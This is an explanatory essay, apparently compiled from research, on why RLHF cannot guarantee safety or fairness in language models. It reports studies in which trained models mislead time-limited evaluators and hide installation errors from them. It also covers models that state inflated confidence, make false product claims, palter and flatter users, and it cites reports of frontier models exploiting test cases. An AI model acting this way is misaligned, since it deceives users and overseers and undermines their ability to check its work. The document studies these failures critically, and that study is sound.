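# The limits of RLHF as a guarantee of safety and fairness in language models

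## How RLHF works and what a guarantee would require

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Evaluators compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they would favour, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted approval. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers later applied it to summarising text and then, with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, to a general assistant. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the central method for fine-tuning the leading chat models, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat.

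RLHF is appealing because most people can tell which of two replies is more polite or more useful, even if they could not write a good reply themselves or state a rule for one. But whatever the model learns about safety and fairness during RLHF also comes from judgements of particular answers, and it is an open question how much assurance such judgements can support.

### One prompt and two answers

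Training starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. Such a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts in this step for InstructGPT. The resulting model serves as the reference model in what follows.

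In the next step, people compare answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to several models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The evaluator preferred the second answer, which was more up to date and also longer and more cautious. The recorded choice doesn't show which of these features decided it.

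The reward model turns such choices into scores. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two answers, and r(x,y) for the score of an answer. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores predict an even split among evaluators, a gap of 1 predicts that they choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of them. No particular value of r therefore means "safe" or "acceptable". A high score means that evaluators would probably choose this answer over the alternatives.

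Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the rankings were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors who had supplied the training data, and 69.6% accurate for contractors who had not. The models were therefore almost as accurate for new evaluators from the same pool, but they still mispredicted about three choices in ten.

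In the last step the language model, now called the policy and written π, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Left to itself this process can drift into text that scores highly and is useless, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training maximises the average, over the policy's own answers, of

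r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which measures how far the distribution over answers has moved. The KL weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call the distribution on the right π*. A little rearranging turns the objective into β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

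Under this formula, the ideal policy takes the answers the reference model could already give and reweights them by an exponential of their scores. Suppose the reference model had only the two answers above, giving "Jacob Zuma" 80% of the time and the Ramaphosa answer 20%, and suppose the second scores one point higher. The Ramaphosa answer rises to 40% with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and 93% with β = 0.25. The outdated answer becomes rare but never disappears entirely. Casper and colleagues describe the formula as a form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They note that prejudices learned from internet text are part of that prior and can persist through training. Real training only approximates the formula.

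### Variants, and the part people still play

Best-of-N draws N answers from the model and returns the one with the highest reward score, without changing the model's weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for r expresses the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a way to train the policy directly on the comparisons.

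With AI feedback, a pretrained model makes some or all of the judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists several successful uses of it in fine-tuning language models. People still influence the judgements indirectly, since they write the AI judge's instructions and wrote most of the text it learned from. Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which humans disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time, so it is not a simple substitute for human judgement. Verifiable rewards require no subjective judgement, because a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests.

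Published methods still rely on human comparisons in 2026. Liu and colleagues call RLHF a central framework for aligning language models with human preferences, treat the pipeline above as the standard one, and class AI feedback and verifiable rewards as extensions. They also explain that comparisons are hard to replace because safety, politeness and tone rarely have a single correct answer that a model could imitate or a program could check. It is harder to establish how any one company trains its models. Casper and colleagues asked developers in 2023 to disclose how they select evaluators, what feedback they collect and how they fit their reward models, and a survey of methods cannot replace those disclosures. Human preferences are now best described as one training signal among several, probably with the most influence where automatic checking is impossible.

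### What would count as a guarantee

People who call a model "safe" after RLHF may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a fault became rarer in tests. This is real evidence, but only about the model's behavior in those tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, found the same difficulty in capability benchmarks, reward signals and safety metrics, where the number can improve while the property it stands for remains uncertain.

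A stronger claim puts a statistical bound on the fault over a stated distribution of prompts. Suppose testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from last month's traffic and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about one time in twenty, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate on that traffic is below 0.1%. This holds only if the prompts are a fair sample and the testers recognise failures, and it extends to next month only if next month's users resemble last month's. Even within this bound, a service with a million conversations a day could fail almost a thousand times daily, and someone who makes a thousand independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want safety tests to fix the number of attempts in advance. The mathematical certificates and drift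 bounds that researchers have proposed also hold only under their stated conditions.

The strongest claim is that the fault cannot occur. The formula for the ideal policy shows fairly clearly that RLHF cannot support this claim. The formula's exponential factor is greater than zero for any finite score, so an answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability after training. RLHF can make a bad answer extremely rare, but it has no step that removes one. Systems outside the model sometimes can. For example, a filter can block a particular string completely, but it does not stop a paraphrase.

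Fairness needs the same care, with the extra complication that the word has several exact meanings. Take a model that screens job applicants. Demographic parity holds if it accepts the same share of each group. Equalized odds holds if qualified applicants have the same chance of acceptance whichever group they belong to, and unqualified applicants do too. Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals: the decision about a person should be the same as it would have been had that person belonged to another group, with everything that depends on group membership changed accordingly. (Testers often approximate this by swapping a name or a stated race in the prompt, which is a weaker check because it leaves the rest of the application as it was.)

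These definitions can conflict. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another are qualified, and the model accepts 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in both. The model satisfies equalized odds, but it accepts 58% of the first group and 34% of the second, so it fails demographic parity. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, no screener can satisfy both definitions unless it accepts qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. Anyone who guarantees fairness therefore has to specify which definition they mean.

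The training method also fits these definitions poorly, because an evaluator sees one prompt and two answers, whereas all of the definitions compare treatment across people or across prompts. An evaluator reading a courteous, well-argued rejection letter could not tell from it that the same application under a different name gets an interview. Neither the Bradley-Terry formula nor the KL-penalised objective contains any term for groups. Preference training may still make a model fairer, as a side effect or because developers choose their comparisons with that aim, but the objective does not require it.

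### What InstructGPT was first said to achieve

The earliest claims for RLHF in a general assistant were of the first kind and fairly careful. In January 2022 OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented InstructGPT as much better than GPT-3 at following users' intentions, and as more truthful and less toxic. In the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. These are large gains for little extra computation, since the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of what had gone into training GPT-3.

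InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared in both automatic scoring and human ratings. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The model seems to have become better at following instructions, whether they asked for respectful or toxic text. The comparisons had trained it to do this, because Ouyang and colleagues had told evaluators to put helpfulness first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Their model with supervised fine-tuning alone was the least toxic, but evaluators also liked it least, possibly because its answers were very short or degenerate.

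Bias did not improve even under those conditions. The researchers used two datasets of paired sentences, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, where the sentences in a pair differ in, say, the gender of a pronoun. They measured how evenly the model divided its probability between the two. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit and counts as unbiased; a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits. By this measure, InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3, and the instruction to be respectful, which had reduced toxicity, made it more biased.

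That last result is weaker than it sounds. The measure counts a strong leaning against the stereotype as just as biased as an equally strong leaning towards it, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the instructed model might simply have been more certain of its outputs in general. The experiment establishes only that toxicity and bias are separate properties, and that progress on one was no evidence of progress on the other.

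RLHF can reduce bias. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that more RLHF training lowered bias in every condition on BBQ, a question-answering test of reliance on social stereotypes. For the model with 175 billion parameters, an instruction to avoid bias, combined with step-by-step reasoning, cut the bias score by 84% compared with asking the question alone. A second experiment, on decisions about students, shows why the choice of fairness definition matters. Without special instructions, larger models discriminated more against Black students. Telling the models not to rely on race did not produce equal treatment, because they then discriminated in favour of Black students.

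### Problems inside the method, and problems that come with it

By 2023 the literature on such failures was large and scattered. Casper and colleagues collected it and sorted the problems by the step where they arise: gathering feedback, fitting the reward model, or training the policy, with a small extra group for the interaction between the last two. They classed 13 problems as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could address them, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would require a method other than RLHF.

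| Step | Tractable, for example | Fundamental, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Evaluators make careless mistakes; the pool is unrepresentative; a malicious evaluator poisons the data | People cannot judge very difficult work well; a persuasive wrong answer can mislead them |
| Reward model | Testing a reward model is difficult and expensive | One score cannot represent a diverse society; optimising an imperfect score invites answers that exploit its errors |
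| Policy | Adversarial prompts defeat the training; answers lose diversity | A policy can fail in new situations even if every training reward was correct |
| Reward model and policy together | Errors build up as each shapes the other's data | None listed |

Better pay, more time and better quality control will reduce evaluators' careless mistakes, but they will not enable a person to check work that exceeds human understanding. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, belongs in both columns because it comes partly from evaluators' biases, which can be corrected, and partly from the permanent gap between what people approve of and what is good for them.

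Some of the fundamental problems can arise without any human failing. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an evaluator compares two actions. Action A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Action B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0. Even by the evaluator's own scores, B is worth 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the choices will rank A higher. Asking for numerical ratings would recover the missing information, but it would take more effort and the ratings would be less consistent between evaluators.

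Casper and colleagues describe the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and several of their own classifications as marginal. They class vulnerability to adversarial prompts as tractable, although they concede that no one has yet achieved certified robustness against realistic attacks. They class failure in new situations as fundamental, but it results from learning on a finite sample, which every machine learning method does. They also regard the difficulty of representing a diverse society, another fundamental problem, as a limit of alignment in general. Calling a problem fundamental therefore does not imply that another technique would avoid it. Both categories include conditions that a guarantee would require and that RLHF does not yet meet.

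Defenders of RLHF can reply that nobody responsible offered it as a guarantee, and the record largely supports them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the InstructGPT paper that alignment techniques are "not a panacea" and should be one tool in a broader safety ecosystem. Christiano told TIME that RLHF stood out as "a very early and natural step" towards a solution. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his post of January 2023, he stood by his reasons for having worked on it but rejected loosely equating progress in RLHF with progress in alignment. Casper and colleagues do not call for abandoning it either. They recommend defence in depth, which means using several safeguards that are unlikely to fail in the same cases.

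The reply answers the charge of overclaiming well, but as an argument for safety it depends on the other layers, and especially on whether they fail independently. If RLHF misses one harmful request in a hundred and an independent filter does too, one in ten thousand gets past both, but if both miss the same requests, one in a hundred still gets through. Casper and colleagues admit that independent layers may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's weaknesses are common to machine learning as a whole. They also identify an overlap within RLHF itself. Developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results, so human approval is both the training signal and the test. If evaluators missed an error the first time, they are likely to miss it again.

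## Training toward answers that look right to the evaluator

An error that evaluators miss does more harm in training than in an ordinary inspection, because the reward model learns to score the flawed answer as if it were sound, and the policy then produces more answers like it. This can happen without any intention to deceive. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(r/β), and the reward r predicts what evaluators will think of the answer, which may differ from what they would think if they knew more.

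Suppose a reference model answers hard questions correctly 40% of the time, gives an obviously wrong answer another 40% of the time, and gives a wrong answer that sounds right in the remaining 20%. Evaluators approve of everything that sounds right, so the model starts with 60% approval. Let the answers they approve of score 2 and the others 0, with β = 1. Training raises the share of correct answers to 61%, but it also raises the share of convincing wrong answers to 31%, leaving only 8% obviously wrong. The proportion of wrong answers that evaluators accept rises from a third to 79%. If the convincing wrong answers score 3 instead, perhaps because an invented argument can be tidier than a true one, training leaves correctness at 40% but raises approval to 95%.

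How close real training comes to either outcome depends on how well evaluators can tell a right answer from a convincing one.

### Evaluators with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with real people on two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently.

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). The model chose between two options and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and they could write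 and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for its problem, 34 on average. Evaluators earned more for accurate verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model built from people's judgements of arguments on the same task, and another against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They based this choice on a pilot study in which students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This substitute reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the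 verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
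| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares them on the same questions. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. Lack of effort does not explain this result, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's answers and wrote slightly more tests.

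RLHF changed the wrong answers themselves. Before RLHF, arguments for the wrong option often contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards, they were more coherent and used more persuasive evidence, some of it invented. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The pre-RLHF model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests.

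Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs, which made the setup unrealistic and easy to exploit, may account for a significant portion of the findings. The reward models for the reading task scored arguments without seeing the passage, so they could reward plausible arguments but not check whether they were true. During training, the policy saw only the opening of each passage. In nearly nine out of ten cases, the opening did not contain enough to settle the question, so about the best the policy could do was guess and then argue well.

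The critics then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, used a newer base model, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70%. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern seems to depend on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text. The critics did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. The original team replied that they withheld the passage deliberately, to imitate judges with no time to check a long document, and that developers with limited computing power often truncate texts.

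Both sides accept that a reward based on too little information will produce persuasive errors. They disagree about whether a reward this limited is a fair stand-in for human evaluators. The critics seem to have the stronger case on the reading task, where a developer who supplies the full text should expect a much smaller effect, and possibly none. The programming result is harder to dismiss because truncation was milder, affecting about a third of the problems, and the reward resembled what the evaluators actually did. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, so the experiment cannot show how much expertise would help.

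### Evaluators who see part of the work

Modern assistants search the web, run commands and edit files, but the person rating the result may see only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns in that situation. In the paper's model, the evaluator uses some observations to form a belief about what happened, then judges by the value they expect under that belief.

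Write J for the true average value of what a policy does, and J_obs for its average value as evaluators judge it. Evaluators overrate some outcomes and underrate others. If E⁺ is the average amount of overrating and E⁻ the average amount of underrating, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Standard RLHF maximises J_obs. Let π_obs be the policy that looks best and π* the policy that is truly best, and suppose that π_obs is not truly best and π* does not look best. Then π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* but a lower J. By the equation, π_obs must have a larger E⁺ (overrating), a smaller E⁻ (underrating), or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overrating deceptive inflation. They call the reduction in underrating overjustification when it comes with a loss of true value. They prove that a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of the two, assuming that the same events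 always produce the same observations.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant installing software. Suppose installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, failure with a visible error message −5, failure with the message hidden −6, and not trying at all 0. An honest attempt is then worth 0.5 on average, and an attempt that hides errors is worth 0. But a hidden failure leaves an empty log, as if the assistant had never tried. An evaluator who sees an empty log and puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% will score it −0.6. An attempt that hides errors then appears to be worth 2.7 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest one. Training will favour hiding errors unless the evaluator puts the chance that an empty log means a hidden failure above 83%.

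A more suspicious evaluator would solve that problem but create the opposite one in other cases. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the assistant can switch on a detailed log that the user would rather not read. Success without the log is worth 6 to the user, and success with it is worth 5. An evaluator who thinks silence is equally likely to mean that the assistant did nothing gives silence a 3, so the long log scores higher and the user is worse off, which is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor accounting for last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

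The same problems arise with DPO, because it learns from the same judgements. They shrink if the training method accounts for what evaluators can see. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version with the evaluator's exact beliefs built in found it in three. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices fitted more than one set of values, so even unlimited comparisons could not have settled which was right. When no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about their values. But real evaluators differ in what they believe, and developers have to infer those beliefs.

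The theorem from Lang and colleagues also doesn't establish how often the best-looking policy differs from the best policy, only what must go wrong when it does. Measuring how often requires experiments, which would have all the difficulties of the one on reading.

### Confident wording

An evaluator who sees everything can still mistake an answer's style for quality. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, verbose or flattering. Assertiveness is hard to study in ordinary comparisons because the more confident answer may also be better.

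Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence by comparing copies of the same answer that differed only in a confidence score. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a random score from 7 to 10 to one copy of each answer and from 0 to 3 to the other. A reward model and a model trained with DPO, which contains an implicit reward, both consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the dataset marked the answer as the better or the worse of its pair. When the researchers gave the worse answer a high score and the better answer a low one, both models chose the worse answer far more often than they had without the scores.

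This shows a bias in the reward, but not necessarily in the human raters. Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models may have learned to favor stated confidence from some other source. Either way, the policy earns more reward by claiming more confidence.

The natural result is poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model answers a hundred questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 20 points.

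Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report among the evidence that models trained with RLHF tend to be overconfident in the probabilities they assign to possible outputs, possibly because the training sharpens those probabilities. Leng and colleagues studied the confidence a model states in words or numbers, which is what a user sees. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, models with only supervised fine-tuning spread their stated confidence over the scale, but after RLHF or DPO it clustered near the top. In a wider set of experiments, ordinary RLHF generally improved accuracy but made calibration worse.

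The researchers also found that they could repair much of this. In one method they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers the dataset marks as better and low confidence on those it marks as worse. In another they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence line, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. With a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8. Both methods lowered the calibration error without a serious loss of accuracy. With the retrained reward model, Llama3-8B's calibration error on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 6.44 points lower than after ordinary RLHF, and its accuracy was 2.73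 points higher.

So preference training does not inevitably cause overconfidence. But both methods tie confidence to what the dataset or the reward model rates highly, without using the correct answers. If a persuasive mistake scores well, they will reward the policy for being confident about it.

### Claims that come loose from the facts

A model can also make false claims when it has the information to avoid them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. The study tests for this in a simulated shop, where the user wants a product with a particular feature but can see only prices. The assistant can also see the product listings. Depending on the case, the listing for the cheapest item confirms that it has the feature, rules this out, or leaves the question open.

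When the listing ruled out the feature, Llama-3-8b's answers described the item as having it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% of the time afterwards. When the listing left the question open, that rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

To find out whether the model had lost track of the truth or had stopped reporting it, Liang and colleagues asked it the same question in multiple-choice form and used the probability it gave each option as a rough measure of its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. It is near 1 when the claims are unrelated to the beliefs and near 0 when they follow them closely. A model that consistently claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that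 the model had retained most of its knowledge of the facts but had largely stopped reporting it.

Satisfaction still rose, with more than 80% of answers after training earning the top rating. The kind of misleading answer also changed, as paltering became more common after RLHF. Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, so checking only for false sentences would miss it. The average harm to the user from paltering also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 on a scale where a suitable purchase at the lowest price is worth 1 and an unsuitable purchase −1.

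The size of these effects depends heavily on how the models were trained. They came from an earlier project, described in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model played the customer and gave feedback right after the conversation, before learning whether the purchase was any good. This setup is close to a worst case, and no human gave the training feedback. The four kinds of misleading language in the *Machine Bullshit* taxonomy increased by roughly 27% to 58% in the shopping tests, but by only 8% to 10% on a broader set of assistant tasks and 4% to 10% on political questions. Those categories are also hard to apply. Human judges agreed on them only slightly more than chance would predict, although the AI judge that did the labelling matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time. The false claims about products are firmer evidence, because each one can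 be checked against the product listing.

*RLHS* also offers a remedy, which is to collect the evaluator's feedback after the outcome is known. Once the simulated customer chooses, another model simulates the result, for example that the television does not have the promised resolution, and the evaluator sees this before giving feedback. Satisfaction and the real value to the customer both rose during training with this method, whereas with immediate feedback satisfaction rose while real value fell below zero. Human participants in an online study also did better with models trained this way and were more satisfied.

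The method works because the assistant's sales talk cannot change the simulated result, so raising false hopes is no longer rewarded. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the evaluator sees more of what matters. Shopping outcomes are easy to simulate, since a listing shows whether the product meets the customer's needs. The consequences of medical or career advice would be much harder to simulate, because they may take years to appear and depend on many other things.

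### Critics and automatic checks

Developers can also help evaluators by using another model, which might point out a fault that a person cannot find in a long answer within three minutes. This should work in principle, because people often recognise a fault when shown it, even if they would not have found it themselves.

In the version of the earlier example where convincing wrong answers score 3, training leaves correctness at 40%. If a critic exposes half of the convincing wrong answers before evaluators score them, correctness rises to 54% instead. This gain is worthwhile, but evaluators would still accept 80% of the remaining wrong answers, because training now favours errors that get past both the person and the critic. A critic that invents faults creates another problem by lowering the scores of good answers.

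A fair test of critics therefore has to include errors that people find persuasive. Wen and colleagues credit William Saunders and colleagues with doing this in 2022, but say that most work on assisting evaluators, including critiques, debate and generated tests, has not. They also tested a probe that looks for signs of error in a model's internal activations. The probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly when a model was deliberately trained to write them on cue, but it did little better than guessing on programs that ordinary RLHF had made misleading. A critic that catches planted bugs could likewise miss the errors that RLHF makes persuasive.

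Automatic checking looks more promising than human evaluation because fatigue and persuasive writing don't affect a test suite's results. Wen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for it. They repeated their training with correctness as the reward, so that a program earned nothing unless it passed every test. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew far less than it had under the flawed rewards. Evaluators also became better calibrated on programming.

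But the reward that had produced the misleading programs also came from an automatic check, which ran two tests where the full suite averaged 34. The policy learned to satisfy this check, and the benefit depended on how much of the task the check covered. Stronger models can have the same problem. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describing frontier models that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of doing the task. They caution that these examples come from particular setups and do not show how common the behaviour is.

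A check can also test the answer without testing the explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy only for choosing the correct option on the reading task, it chose correctly more often, but its arguments did not improve and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. That kind of training does little for a user who needs to know why an answer is right. Someone would have to judge the explanations separately, and there is usually no test suite for them.

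## How a small preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

Agreeing with the user is often the easiest way to produce an answer that looks right, because the user already believes the conclusion. Researchers dispute how much sycophancy comes from the comparisons that RLHF learns from. If the cause is evaluators' choices, developers could collect different ones, but new data would not fix a flaw in the method of learning from comparisons.

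### What evaluators and reward models preferred in 2023

The early evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when the user asked "Are you sure?" When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell most for Llama 2, by 27%, and least for GPT-4.

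To find out whether human feedback rewarded sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the paired answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then fitted a logistic regression to predict people's choices from those features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for agreement was small, other things being equal.

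A second experiment tested truth against agreement on 266 misconceptions. The researchers wrote or generated answers that corrected each misconception. They also generated answers that endorsed it, and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts to make the test hard. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually won, but it lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery cannot explain their mistakes. They seem to have had the same trouble as the evaluators who had three minutes to check an argument about a long passage.

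Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds they measured became rarer. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning. They concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause, but could not say when optimisation would make the problem worse.

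### From a reward to a change in behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give that condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. Let g(y) equal 1 if an answer y endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, so that the average of g is the rate of agreement. They examine how this rate changes between the reference model and the ideal policy that RLHF aims for.

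Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of the KL weight, so their β becomes 1/β in the formulas here, and a smaller β still means stronger optimisation. Because the ideal policy reweights answers by exp(r/β), the new average of g is the reference model's average of g·exp(r/β), divided by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. Subtracting the old average of g leaves

change in g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

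where the covariance is over answers from the reference model. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights than answers that do not. Nothing in the derivation is special to agreement, so g could equally record politeness, length or refusal.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes more concrete. Let p be the reference model's rate of agreement, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Then

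change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the reference model's responses vary between agreeing and not agreeing. It is largest when the model agrees half the time and zero when it always or never agrees.

With weak optimisation β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

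p(1 − p)(average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β.

When optimisation is weak, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting answers, and decreases if they have a lower one. Under stronger optimisation, the exponential weighting gives more influence to the highest-scoring answers of each kind, so the averages alone may no longer determine whether sycophancy increases or decreases.

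### From comparisons to a reward

The gap in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections comes from evaluators' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second. Only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correction, show directly whether agreement earns more than correction. If evaluators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds, over mixed pairs, that the agreeing answer wins.

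Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and evaluators pick the agreeing answer in 60% of mixed pairs. Suppose also that all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another. The gap between the two rewards is then ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Training multiplies the odds of agreement, initially 3 to 7, by 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, the multiplier is 1.5 and agreement rises to 39%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 58 and agreement rises to 96%.

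| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

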